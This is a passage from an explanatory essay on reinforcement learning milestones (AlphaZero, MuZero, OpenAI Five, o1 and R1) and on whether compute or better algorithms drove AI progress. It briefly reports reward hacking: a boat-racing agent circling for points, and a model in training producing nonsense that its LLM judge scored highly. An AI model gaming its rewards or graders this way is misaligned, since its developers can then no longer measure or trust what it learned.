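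Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the method depended on Go. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the meaning of a Go position. This isn't true of chess, where pawns only move forward, so the new program, AlphaZero, didn't use this shortcut. Its settings were the same for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except for the amount of random exploration, which the team scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

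In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Chess players complained that Stockfish had too little memory and that the fixed limit of one minute per move was unnatural. DeepMind repeated the chess match under better conditions in 2018, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

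Brundage had written that people should consider these methods more general if they succeeded through self-play alone or reached superhuman play in other games. Both happened within 21 months of his essay. But DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess couldn't play Go.

### A program that learns its own model of the game

AlphaZero could look ahead only because its programmers had given it the rules, in the form of a simulator that returned the exact position following any move. A robot or a business has no such simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaced the simulator with a model it learned for itself.

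The model has three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs a new hidden state and the points the move would earn immediately. The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. If the model predicts in Ms. Pac-Man that going left would earn 10 points immediately and 200 later, while going up would earn nothing immediately but 250 later, going up looks better. The program can search further from each new hidden state without making moves in the real game.

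In training, the program uses its model to predict five moves ahead and compares the predictions with the points actually scored, the later results and the moves its search ranked highest. It then adjusts all the parts together. The hidden state only has to lead to correct predictions, so it need not resemble a maze or a board, and the model can ignore scenery that never affects the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and beat the previous best program at 42 of 57 Atari games. Until then, the methods that did well at Atari had been poor at chess and Go, and vice versa. Longer searches kept helping MuZero in Go but stopped helping in Atari after about 100 simulations per move, which suggests that its learned model was less accurate for Atari. MuZero also scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, because a model of the game helps little if the program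 never finds a reward.

### A longer and messier game

Dota 2, the video game that Brockman described to Congress, differs more from Go. Two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, and each team sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. OpenAI Five used no tree search, and OpenAI had used the same learning algorithm and much of the same code to train a robot hand to turn a block.

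OpenAI Five had more help than the Atari player. It received the state of the game as thousands of numbers instead of a picture. People who knew the game decided how much reward to give for gold, kills and other partial successes, and hand-written scripts bought many of the items. The matches also allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

During ten months of training, OpenAI repeatedly changed the network, as the game's publisher did the rules. To avoid restarting training each time, OpenAI developed a procedure called surgery, which copied the old weights into the new network while preserving the old network's skill. This is a form of transfer, but only between versions of one game, and engineers had to set it up.

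| System | Tasks the method learned | Tasks per trained network | What the developers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player, 2015 | 49 games | 1 | Screen, score, end-of-game signal, joystick moves |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 1 | Rules, perfect simulator, final result, symmetry of the board |
| AlphaZero | Go, chess, shogi | 1 | Rules, perfect simulator, final result, a coding of each game's pieces and moves |
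| MuZero | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games | 1 | Legal moves in the current position, score or result |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 (and, with the same algorithm, a robot hand) | 1 | Readout of the game state, hand-weighted rewards, scripts for purchases |

All five could also practise in the real game as often as their developers could afford.

### Objections and what became of them

Brundage had anticipated the third column of this table, arguing that researchers had mostly demonstrated general approaches for building narrow systems. That kind of progress doesn't imply much progress towards general systems. He thought general systems would need transfer, which had "yet to have its Atari/AlphaGo moment". This is a problem for any argument that moves directly from Atari and Go to AGI, and none of the five systems resolves it.

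General systems came from work outside games, and reinforcement learning had little to do with them. GPT-3 was one by 2020. In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of them. But Gato learned by imitating records of what people and other programs had done, much as a language model imitates text. Its success at many tasks also didn't show that learning one had helped much with the others.

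Karpathy's *AlphaGo, in Context* (2017) objected that Go was an unusually convenient problem. It has no randomness, both players see everything, the moves are discrete, and a perfect simulator is available. Games are short, the result is clear and quick to obtain, and there were many human games to learn from. He contrasted this with a robot that picks products off warehouse shelves, which has hardly any of these advantages.

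Researchers soon showed that reinforcement learning could work without several of the conveniences. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, MuZero planned without a simulator, and OpenAI Five played long games with only a partial view. But each system gave up only some of the conveniences. All of them kept a clear score and practice that was easy to repeat, which the warehouse robot lacks.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaZero had started from a blank slate. DeepMind had built in the tree search, the rules and a network whose layers matched the grid of the board. Marcus took this as evidence that AI needs more built-in structure, and thought open-ended problems would require still more, including ways to represent objects, places and causes. Silver and colleagues had listed most of AlphaZero's built-in knowledge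 themselves. When they encoded moves as a plain list instead of in the shape of the board, the chess program learned slightly more slowly but ended up almost as strong. MuZero later removed the rules from the search. Both programs kept the tree search, so Marcus was right that AlphaZero had not started from a blank slate, but the trend was towards building in less.

The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* made nearly the opposite complaint, that these programs begin with too little knowledge. It compared them to a person who has never played any game, is told only which moves are valid, and loses thousands of times before working out the aim. A human beginner would ask what the aim is. Both criticisms hold that a useful learner should bring knowledge to a new task. Marcus wanted designers to supply that knowledge, but it could also come from earlier learning.

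Alex Irpan, who worked on robots at Google, made the most practical objection. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), he wrote that when people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he reckoned this was right at least 70% of the time. The methods needed enormous amounts of practice and exploited badly designed rewards. In one boat-racing game, a program learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets that gave points, and never finished the race. The methods were also unreliable. On a simple test in which the program balances a pendulum, 3 of his 10 runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random seeds.

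Irpan saw no reason in principle why the methods couldn't improve, and listed what made a problem suitable for them, such as unlimited practice, a reward that is hard to cheat and the chance to play against oneself. About two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had dealt with most of the problems Irpan had raised. He cited methods that need less practice, that learn from people's preferences when nobody can write down a reward, and that cope with unfamiliar conditions. Irpan shortened his timelines in 2020. Still, his list remained a good guide to where reinforcement learning would succeed next.

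The last of these disputes was over whether general intelligence rests on a few powerful ideas or on many separate tools, a question Yudkowsky had long argued about with the economist Robin Hanson. In October 2017 Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for the first view, because a simple design had played better after discarding everything people knew about Go. Hanson replied in *What Evidence in AlphaGo Zero?* that the simplicity of a program for one narrow task is little evidence of how complicated a general system must be.

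Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange. On his view, intelligence consists of many tools, and some of them may well be simple. Go has simple rules, so AlphaGo Zero was nearly as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's. AlphaZero and MuZero support Yudkowsky somewhat more, since one tool worked for 60 games. GPT-3 is even harder for Hanson to explain, though he could answer that its many skills came from the huge variety of its training text and that only the training procedure is simple.

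### Rewards for language models

Unlike the systems in the table, which started from random weights, a language model has already learned a great deal from text when reinforcement learning begins. This largely answers The Gradient's complaint. At first, companies used reinforcement learning mainly to make models helpful and polite, with rewards based on which answers people preferred. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 got 74% of problems right, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o got 12%.

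OpenAI published few details, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method for its model R1. The model receives a mathematics problem and writes, say, eight solutions. A simple program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right solutions score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. (DeepSeek also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards.) Training then makes every word of the right solutions more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. For programming problems, the reward comes from running the code on tests. If all eight solutions are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, much as the Atari player learned nothing from Montezuma's Revenge.

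DeepSeek applied this to a model that had seen no worked examples of such reasoning, except any in its ordinary training text. Its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. The company avoided using another neural network to grade the answers, because a model in training can learn to exploit flaws in its grading.

Mathematics problems with known answers have most of the conveniences that Karpathy lists for Go. The model receives the whole problem, chooses from a fixed set of words, and gets a clear verdict within seconds, and there is plenty of human work to start from. Formal proofs resemble Go even more closely. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's search, and uses a proof-checking program in place of the game's rules. Together with a geometry program, it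 reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A version of Google's general model Gemini reached gold the following year. Hassabis, who is describing his own company's products, writes that recent Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, so the claim that these methods are general now extends well beyond games.

### Whether the gains spread

These models are general systems before reinforcement learning begins, so the open question is whether what they learn from it transfers to other kinds of tasks. The companies' own early results were mixed. In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred answers from an early version of o1 to GPT-4o's for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for personal writing or editing. DeepSeek reported that R1 was worse at role-play and long conversations than the model it was built from.

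Such comparisons can't isolate what mathematical training alone does, because companies train released models on many things. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one model only on mathematics. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved at other kinds of reasoning and kept their general skills. Copies trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at other tasks. The paper also examined more than 20 published reasoning models, and in most of those that had improved at mathematics, the gains didn't transfer to other areas. Training on mathematics can therefore improve other skills, but this depends on how developers train the model.

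How well training transfers also depends on what the model already knows. Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on six kinds of problem and tested whether training on one kind helped with the others. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science questions, which are common in ordinary training text, even when they trained on another field. They improved much more at logic puzzles, simulating what a program would do, and questions about tables when they practised those directly. This suggests that reinforcement learning partly brings out abilities the model had picked up from text.

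Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argued that reinforcement learning does little more than make models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better. With hundreds, the base models without that training caught up and often solved more problems. Some of those successes could be lucky guesses, since 256 random guesses at a whole number from 0 to 999 would include the answer 23% of the time. But the pattern also appeared in programming, where random guessing has almost no chance of success, and the team checked samples of the models' reasoning.

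In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia responded by training a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. The two findings are compatible if short training mostly makes a model more reliable and long training can add something new. Reliability matters in itself, because a system that is right once in a hundred attempts is of little use unless somebody can pick out the right one.

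Chess shows that the transfer is far from complete. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, had a rating of about 1,030 on Maxim Saplin's leaderboard for language models. If that scale matches the human one, a modest club player rated 1,500 would score 94% against it. Google's sister laboratory had built a program that taught itself superhuman chess eight years earlier. Chess is as logical as any olympiad problem, but practice at mathematics hadn't made Gemini a good player.

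In results from 2026, models also did far better on FrontierMath, where a computer can easily check the answers, than in Kirgis and colleagues' test of open-ended research. The gap could reflect poor transfer, but open-ended research may simply be harder. Hassabis writes that Google has applied the system that won gold to open-ended challenges in science and engineering, but he gives no measure of how well it did. He also calls some of his company's science programs "highly specialized" and thinks the largest breakthroughs will need general systems.

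Brockman is now far more confident than he was when he testified before Congress. In a podcast reported in The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*, he said it was settled that text-based models can reach AGI. François Chollet, who designs tests of how efficiently systems learn new skills, disagrees. He thinks current models must relearn everything from scratch outside the areas of their training. The 2025 studies found real transfer to familiar kinds of reasoning and much less to unfamiliar ones, which fits neither position well.

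### Learning from experience

If transfer is limited, developers can try to give systems practice at every task. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed something like this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that progress from imitating human data was slowing and that imitation alone can't produce knowledge people don't yet have. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more by interacting with its proof checker.

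For tasks without a checker, they suggested taking rewards from measurements of the world. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's feedback could determine how much each measurement counts. According to The Decoder, Silver has since founded a company to pursue this kind of learning, so he now has a financial stake in the idea as well as a reputational one.

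Karpathy had become doubtful about reinforcement learning. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he called it terrible, though better than what came before, and compared it to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may write thousands of words of reasoning and then receive only a signal that its answer was right or wrong. That signal carries at most one bit of information, and training applies it to every word. If the model makes several mistakes before reaching the right answer, training makes those mistakes more likely too. A person would review the work to see which steps had helped.

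Judging each step separately would give more information, but it usually requires another language model as the judge. Karpathy described a case in which a model in training suddenly got almost perfect scores. Its solutions had turned into nonsense that the judge happened to rate highly, which is the same kind of loophole as in Irpan's boat example.

The two positions conflict less over mathematics than over other domains. A system can learn from a weak signal when a computer can easily check millions of attempts, as AlphaZero and R1 both showed. Silver and Sutton's health assistant would have to wait weeks to learn whether its advice had worked, and each attempt would need a willing person. They expect learned models of the world to make up for this by letting a system plan and practise inside the model, as MuZero does. But MuZero learned its model from games it could restart at will, which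 a health assistant could not do with patients.

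## Better algorithms or more compute

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five needed so much practice that only a rich company could pay for it. A forecaster extrapolating this progress has to ask how much of it came from spending. A laboratory can raise its largest training budget from $1 million to $10 million, and perhaps later to $10 billion, but at some point nobody can afford another tenfold increase. A better algorithm makes every later run cheaper, even if budgets stop growing.

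The argument for shorter timelines assumes that algorithms and computing power will both keep improving. Computing power seems to have contributed more to progress so far. *AI and Compute*, a report from CSET, a policy institute in Washington, describes the typical record-setting model as a larger network that uses more powerful computers, with no new conceptual advance.

### Eighteen doublings

A month before Brockman's testimony, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many calculations went into training well-known AI systems. It used petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the 2012 image contest, trained for about five and a half days on two graphics cards, each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second. OpenAI assumed that the training used a third of that capacity, which gives about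 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Five years later, AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, some 300,000 times as much.

A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings. OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, and later changed it to 3.4. At 3.5 months each, the doublings take 64 months. Computing power that doubled every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, would have grown only 12-fold in that time.

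Faster chips explain a small part of the increase. Most of it happened because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and companies were willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the systems in OpenAI's sample trained on one to eight GPUs, and over the next two years the large ones used 10 to 100. Buying more chips than that brought little benefit at first, because researchers didn't know how to divide the work among them efficiently. OpenAI credits part of the later growth to new methods that removed this limit, so some of the extra spending was worthwhile only because algorithms had improved.

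Brockman told Congress that compute could continue to increase substantially each year for at least five more years. The increases continued, but more slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, or doubles every 5.2 months. At that rate, it grows about 390,000-fold in eight years. Eight more years at the 2018 pace, a doubling every 3.5 months, would have multiplied training compute by about 180 million, which is more than 450 times as much growth.

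Even 390,000-fold is too high if the starting point is AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than was usual for its time. By one estimate, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. At OpenAI's rate, it would have used several hundred times as much. A trend line that ends on an unusually large project, as OpenAI's did, tends to be too steep.

### How long anyone could pay

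Two months after OpenAI published its estimate, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the trend would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. By his calculation, the cost of the largest experiment was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His formula contains a small slip. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings his deadlines forward by a few months.)

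Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. He assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it spent on the Manhattan Project. The companies would reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add only another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years, and he called Brockman's forecast of at least five more years bold.

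He also asked what that much compute might achieve. One natural milestone is the number of operations needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years of childhood. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but their median of 10¹⁸ operations per second gives about 7 million petaflop/s-days. On OpenAI's trend, the largest experiment would pass this within 3.5 years. At fivefold growth a year, reaching it from AlphaGo Zero's level would take about five years.

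The milestone is of little use for forecasting without an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a child. The lowest estimate of the brain's computing power puts the milestone at only 200 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that to learn one board game. Machines may also need more practice than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which at an hour each is nearly 300 years of play. Running a simulated brain for that long instead of 18 years would delay the milestone by 14 months on OpenAI's trend. The compute needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems was still decades away. Carey thought that AGI could arrive before or after the 300-year milestone, so his calculation supports wide uncertainty more than an early date.

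### Why faster growth can be bad news

Brockman had treated the growth in compute as a reason to take near-term AGI seriously. Ben Garfinkel replied in another guest post for AI Impacts, *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018), that the same data could be a reason to take it less seriously. If researchers had used far more compute than anyone realised to achieve the progress people had already seen, each doubling of compute had produced less improvement than people thought.

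Suppose a program's score on some test rises by 18 points in 64 months. A forecaster who believes that compute followed Moore's law, doubling every 18 months, counts 3.6 doublings and credits each with 5 points. She then learns that compute actually doubled 18 times, so each doubling was worth only 1 point. When budgets stop growing and compute returns to the Moore's law rate, she should expect the score to rise by 1 point every 18 months instead of 5.

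Garfinkel pointed out that people in other fields usually worry when research spending rises much faster than results. In the drug industry, where new drugs have appeared at a steady rate despite exponentially growing budgets, this pattern is called "Eroom's law" (Moore's law spelled backwards). He thought that anyone who treated AI differently should give a clear reason.

Garfinkel considered one such reason himself, which is that some fixed amount of compute might be nearly enough for AGI. If so, faster growth means that researchers will reach it sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. But a forecaster would need separate evidence for the threshold, such as a convincing estimate based on the brain, which Garfinkel thought would be very hard to find. He also noted that OpenAI had measured only the richest projects. If progress depends more on what a typical talented researcher can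 afford, the trend has little bearing on progress.

This argument about what the 2018 data could prove is hard to fault. Garfinkel's expectation that progress would soon slow and leave people underwhelmed has held up less well. Growth in compute did slow, but language models gained abilities that few people had expected from them. This is only a partial test of the expectation, because compute is still growing fivefold a year, far faster than Moore's law, and companies can still afford it. If prices fall at the rates Carey used, spending on the largest runs has to rise roughly three- to fourfold a year to sustain that growth.

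### Measuring an algorithm at fixed performance

Garfinkel's reasoning allows for better algorithms, which achieve more with the same compute, to contribute to progress. We can't tell from record scores how much they contribute, because a new record usually combines a better method with a larger computer. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) therefore held the score fixed and measured how much compute each new method needed to reach it.

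"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" compares how much compute image classifiers needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy that AlexNet reached on ImageNet in the paper's own re-run. Training compute is the number of operations per photograph, multiplied by the number of photographs in the training set and the number of passes through the set. AlexNet made 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per photograph. EfficientNet, a design from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion, which is 44 times less compute in total. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months over the seven years between them. Moore's law gave an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

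Some steps saved compute in only one of the two ways. GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, needed 2.6 times as many operations per photograph as AlexNet but learned in 8 passes, which reduced total compute 4.3-fold. Hernandez and Brown attribute the total saving to several inventions, including networks with fewer connections and the residual design that had also helped in speech recognition and Go. Most of these inventions apply to many tasks, which fits the idea that deep learning is a general method.

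The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold. A smoother schedule for adjusting the learning rate often changed the measured efficiency of the newer designs by a factor of two to four, without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

Other tasks showed faster gains over shorter periods. The transformer matched an earlier translation system with 61 times less compute after three years. AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level at Go with 8 times less compute after about one year. A second version of OpenAI Five needed 5 times less compute than the first after two months, though part of the original training was wasted on adapting to changes in the game. Researchers had invested heavily in all these tasks and made obvious progress, so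 the results probably overstate the rate for harder problems. Hernandez and Brown thought that some kinds of reasoning might show only small gains.

Progress would have looked much faster if measured in dollars. In a public contest, the cost of training a network to another standard accuracy on ImageNet fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold drop. The number of operations needed to reach that accuracy fell tenfold over four years. The rest of the drop in cost came from cheaper chips, cheaper rental and better use of each chip's capacity.

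Such gains are not unique to deep learning. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 study in which Katja Grace compared progress from algorithms and hardware in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. On one set of industrial planning problems, software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. The person who measured this ran a company that sold such software, and so had an incentive to report fast progress. But the trend suggests that algorithms can improve for decades without explosive growth in compute.

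By 2018, the compute needed for the same performance on ImageNet had fallen 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 300,000-fold growth in OpenAI's compute trend and estimated that "effective compute" had grown 7.5 million-fold. They meant that someone using only 2012 methods would have needed 7.5 million times AlexNet's compute to match the largest systems of 2018. The table below divides the compute trend using the two versions of Moore's law that OpenAI has given.

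| Source of growth, 2012–2018 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and faster chips | 7 to 12 | about 3 |
| More chips and more money | 25,000 to 43,000 | about 15 |
| Better algorithms | 25 | 4.6 |
| Effective compute | 7.5 million | 23 |

On these figures, better algorithms supplied about a fifth of the doublings, more than better chips did but far less than higher spending. Hernandez and Brown considered the figure of 25 an underestimate, because their method only measures savings made after a program first reaches the chosen score. It therefore misses whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with the programs of 2011. They guessed that a scaled-up version of DeepMind's Atari program could easily have needed a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Nobody will run that experiment, so estimates of how much the method misses are mostly opinion.

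Hernandez and Brown saw their findings as a reason to expect slightly faster progress in the short term, and perhaps much more progress in the long term if the trend lasted. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary for general readers, describes a cycle in which a new ability first requires a lot of compute and then requires little as researchers refine the method. If so, each of these efficiency gains depends on someone having first used a lot of compute to produce the ability.

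### The shrinking computer behind AlphaGo

People often cite AlphaGo as an example of efficiency because each new version played better on fewer chips. It used 176 GPUs against Fan Hui, 48 of Google's own chips against Lee Sedol and, according to bit-tech, four for the AlphaGo Zero version. These figures, like Brundage's, cover only the hardware the finished program plays on.

The number of chips fell twelvefold, from 48 to four, although Google was also improving the chips. The earlier fall from 176 GPUs to 48 of Google's chips can't be used to measure a saving in compute, because the two kinds of chip do different amounts of work.

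AlphaGo Zero could play on four chips partly because it had used so much compute in training. It used the most training compute of any system on OpenAI's chart, and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said it had trained on hardware that cost up to $35 million. A well-trained network can immediately judge a position that a weaker one would have to search, so DeepMind could use more compute in training and less in each game. Citing the four chips as evidence of algorithmic progress and the training run as evidence of growing compute therefore partly counts the effect of the training compute twice.

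AlphaZero's eightfold saving is cleaner evidence, since it compares the training compute that two programs needed to reach the same strength.

### Two hours of Atari

A method can also reduce how much practice a system needs. This matters more than reducing computation when practice is slow or dangerous, as it is for a robot or a medical assistant. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that AlphaZero played 21 million games in training, which would take a professional 11,500 years at five games a day.

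The usual test of economical learning is Atari 100k. As *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023) describes it, a program gets 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play, 500 times less than the usual allowance. Its score in each game is

(program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

so 0% is random play and 100% is the human level. The human testers had also had about two hours to get used to each game.

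Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero with three changes. MuZero learns its model of a game from points, results and move choices, which provide little information when points are rare. EfficientZero also predicts the hidden state that will follow each move and compares that prediction with the state it computes from the next real screen. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from on every move, even when nobody scores.

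The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total points over several steps, while MuZero has to predict the points for each step. This helps because in Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball but hard to say in exactly which frame. The third change is in how EfficientZero uses old recordings. A program with little practice to learn from must reuse games it played when it was weaker, and the points in those games understate what it could now achieve. EfficientZero uses fewer moves from older recordings, then searches ahead with its current network to estimate the rest.

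With these changes, the median score rose from 23% for MuZero to 109%, and the mean from 56% to 194%. No earlier program had passed the human level on either measure with so little play. The comparison of hidden states mattered most, since removing it cut the median to 34%. DeepMind's 2015 Atari player had reached a similar median of 96% after about 925 hours of play per game.

Ye and colleagues hoped the result would bring reinforcement learning closer to practical use. EfficientZero beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. Without Breakout, where it scored 1,432%, its mean would fall from 194% to about 145%. It scored 8% in Alien, 2% in Seaquest and 0.1% in Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find. These scores support a more modest conclusion than that of some people with short timelines, who saw the result as a sign that machines were closing one of the last clear gaps between their learning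 and ours.

Atari 100k also leaves out more than half of the 57 games in the standard collection, including Montezuma's Revenge, which MuZero had failed at. EfficientZero still learns each game from random weights, so the test measures neither transfer nor general ability. The human players brought a lifetime of experience with objects and rules to their two hours of practice. The paper's robot tests were three simple tasks in simulation. The method reduces the practice needed by using more computation, since the program keeps searching old positions again with its newest network. That trade would suit a laboratory with plenty of chips and little data.

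### Estimates for language models

By 2025 most of the interest had shifted to language models, and estimates of their algorithmic progress differed far more than estimates of compute.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Performance held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.7-fold | Accuracy on ImageNet |
| Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold (range 1.8 to 5.3) | Error in predicting text |
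| Dario Amodei, 2025 | about 4-fold | None, a personal guess |
| Aaron Scher, 2025 | up to 60-fold | Scores on collections of benchmarks |

Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, gave his figure in an essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap models he thought roughly fit the existing trend. He had an interest in making a competitor's achievement look ordinary. Scher said his own analysis was quick and might be wrong.

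Over three years, a 2.8-fold yearly gain multiplies efficiency by 22 and a 60-fold gain by 216,000, so these estimates can't all measure the same thing. Benchmark scores can jump when developers add training on similar problems, while prediction error changes slowly and is hard to improve that way. Scher also looked at how little compute newer models need to match an ability an earlier model already had. A small model can be trained on a large model's answers, and an estimate that counts only the small model's training leaves out the compute used for the large one. The compute needed to match an existing ability can therefore fall much faster than the compute needed to achieve a new one.

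Another difficulty is that an algorithm's advantage can depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's work implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed important inventions from small models one at a time and accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions from the literature accounted for less than another factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

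Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the network design it replaced, grew with the amount of compute. As an invented example, suppose two designs are equally efficient in a small run and the newer one's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In a run a million times larger, the newer design would be 64 times as efficient. With this effect included, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer. Small models had improved much more slowly than people had assumed.

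Better training data explains some of the rest. In 2024 the DataComp-LM project trained a language model on carefully filtered web pages. The model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on a set of 53 language tests with 6.6 times less compute, though Meta had deliberately trained its model for longer than makes the best use of training compute. In a 2025 essay, Beren Millidge argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies increasingly use large models to filter or write the training text, so better data can also result from earlier spending on compute.

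### Whether the gains would survive without the spending

Forecasters can test whether an improvement came from better algorithms by asking if it would have appeared without larger computers. EfficientZero beats MuZero with the same two hours of play, and GoogLeNet reaches AlexNet's accuracy with less compute than AlexNet used. These gains are evidence of better ideas rather than more compute. Most of the transformer's measured advantage fails the test because it appears only in large, expensive training runs. AlphaGo Zero's ability to run on four chips also partly fails the test.

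Better algorithms and more compute both bring real gains while budgets keep growing. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly threefold, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. From 2012 to 2018 it grew about 18-fold a year, with compute growing faster and efficiency more slowly. The comparison is rough because the two efficiency rates come from different tasks, but it may help explain why slower growth in compute did not bring the disappointment Garfinkel expected.

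The difference matters once spending levels off. Compute would then grow only as fast as its price fell, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 a year on Carey's figures. A forecaster who treats algorithmic progress as fully independent of compute would keep the threefold annual gain in efficiency and expect effective compute to grow 3.6- to 5.3-fold a year. A forecaster who counts only the gains Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, less than 100-fold in 11 years, would expect efficiency to improve by at most about 1.5-fold a year and effective compute to grow 1.8- to 2.7-fold. At that slower rate, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 7 to 11 years, compared with about two and a half at the current pace.

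Even the 1.5 may partly depend on spending, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on spending can therefore keep AI improving after budgets stop growing, but it is too small to replace that growth.

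## What a benchmark win does and does not show

All these measures of algorithmic efficiency hold a score fixed, such as AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet or AlphaGo Zero's strength at Go. They matter to a forecast of AGI only if the score tracks an ability that AGI needs, which the four texts mostly assumed. Critics who think people read too much into benchmarks make at least four separate complaints: a success may not lead towards general ability, a score may measure something other than the ability it is named for, a high average may hide serious failures, and a test may become less informative over time. Each complaint depends on different evidence, so a forecaster can accept one and reject the rest.

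### Progress that may lead nowhere

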